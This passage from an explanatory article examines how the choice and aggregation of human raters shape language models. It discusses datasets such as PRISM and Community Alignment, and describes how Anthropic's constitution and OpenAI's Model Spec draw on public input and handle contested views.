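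They then trained seven models separately on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'.

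"Better" here means better as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but experts also have a view of what counts as toxic. If that view is closer to the women's, models trained on women's ratings will look better by definition. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but it can't show which raters a developer should prefer.

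How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority's rating for each response. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since the 1,761 responses had 5,475 toxicity ratings. Even so, the result gives developers a practical reason, besides fairness, to keep disagreement in the data.

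The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers study such choices in a wider population. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, and links each rating to the rater's background and stated preferences. A developer can therefore recalculate which responses would have won with a different mix of raters. However, the dataset averages only 20 people per country, which is too few to represent most of the countries.

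A broad panel can also choose only from the responses it is shown. According to Ali and colleagues, Community Alignment (2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' responses varied much less than the people's preferences. If all the candidates for the young woman's question are versions of reply C, raters who favour A can only pick the version they dislike least, and they will be recorded as supporters of C. Community Alignment therefore changed how it sampled candidates so that raters saw a wider range of responses.

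Conitzer and colleagues suggest another way to fill gaps in a panel. A developer would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then use it to simulate a representative electorate. But Zhong and colleagues found that models given a person's profile often placed that person too close to the centre of their group, so a simulated electorate could leave out minorities within each group.

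### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for how an AI system should behave. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and the team looked for statements with broad support across the groups.

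One way Polis measures such support is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. A statement accepted by 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another scores 0.18, while one accepted by 60 percent of each group scores 0.36. The first statement would win a simple majority vote if the group that favors it were large enough.

The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this work to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The experiment aimed at common ground among Americans and left out statements that divided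 the groups, so it produced a single set of widely accepted values rather than a model that represents the groups' disagreements.

By contrast, Askell wrote most of the present constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. According to *Claude's constitution*, many other people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training data. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and by default keep its own opinions to itself. This is closest to Overton pluralism, within limits that Anthropic sets for everyone.

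Critics have focused on procedure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote its equivalent mainly for human readers. People will find the constitution harder to challenge if they can't easily understand it.

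OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a guide for training and evaluation and a public reference that outsiders can criticize. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that they largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes where they did not.

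According to Longterm Wiki, a website that summarizes work on AI, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also released the data. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that agreement was 80 percent, that participants came from more than 50 countries, and that OpenAI changed its rules on political content.

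An overall figure of 80 percent could mean that every group agreed with four fifths of the rules, or that a fifth of the participants agreed with hardly any of them. Only the first would be good evidence that the rules suit people in general. OpenAI also chose the survey questions and decided which proposals to accept.

The Model Spec tells models to describe the significant views on contested topics fairly, which is Overton pluralism. It also lets users and developers adjust a model's behaviour within fixed limits, which is a form of steerable pluralism. Neither company tries to match a population's distribution of answers or has published weights for different groups, so when the groups it consults disagree, its own staff decide how much each one counts.
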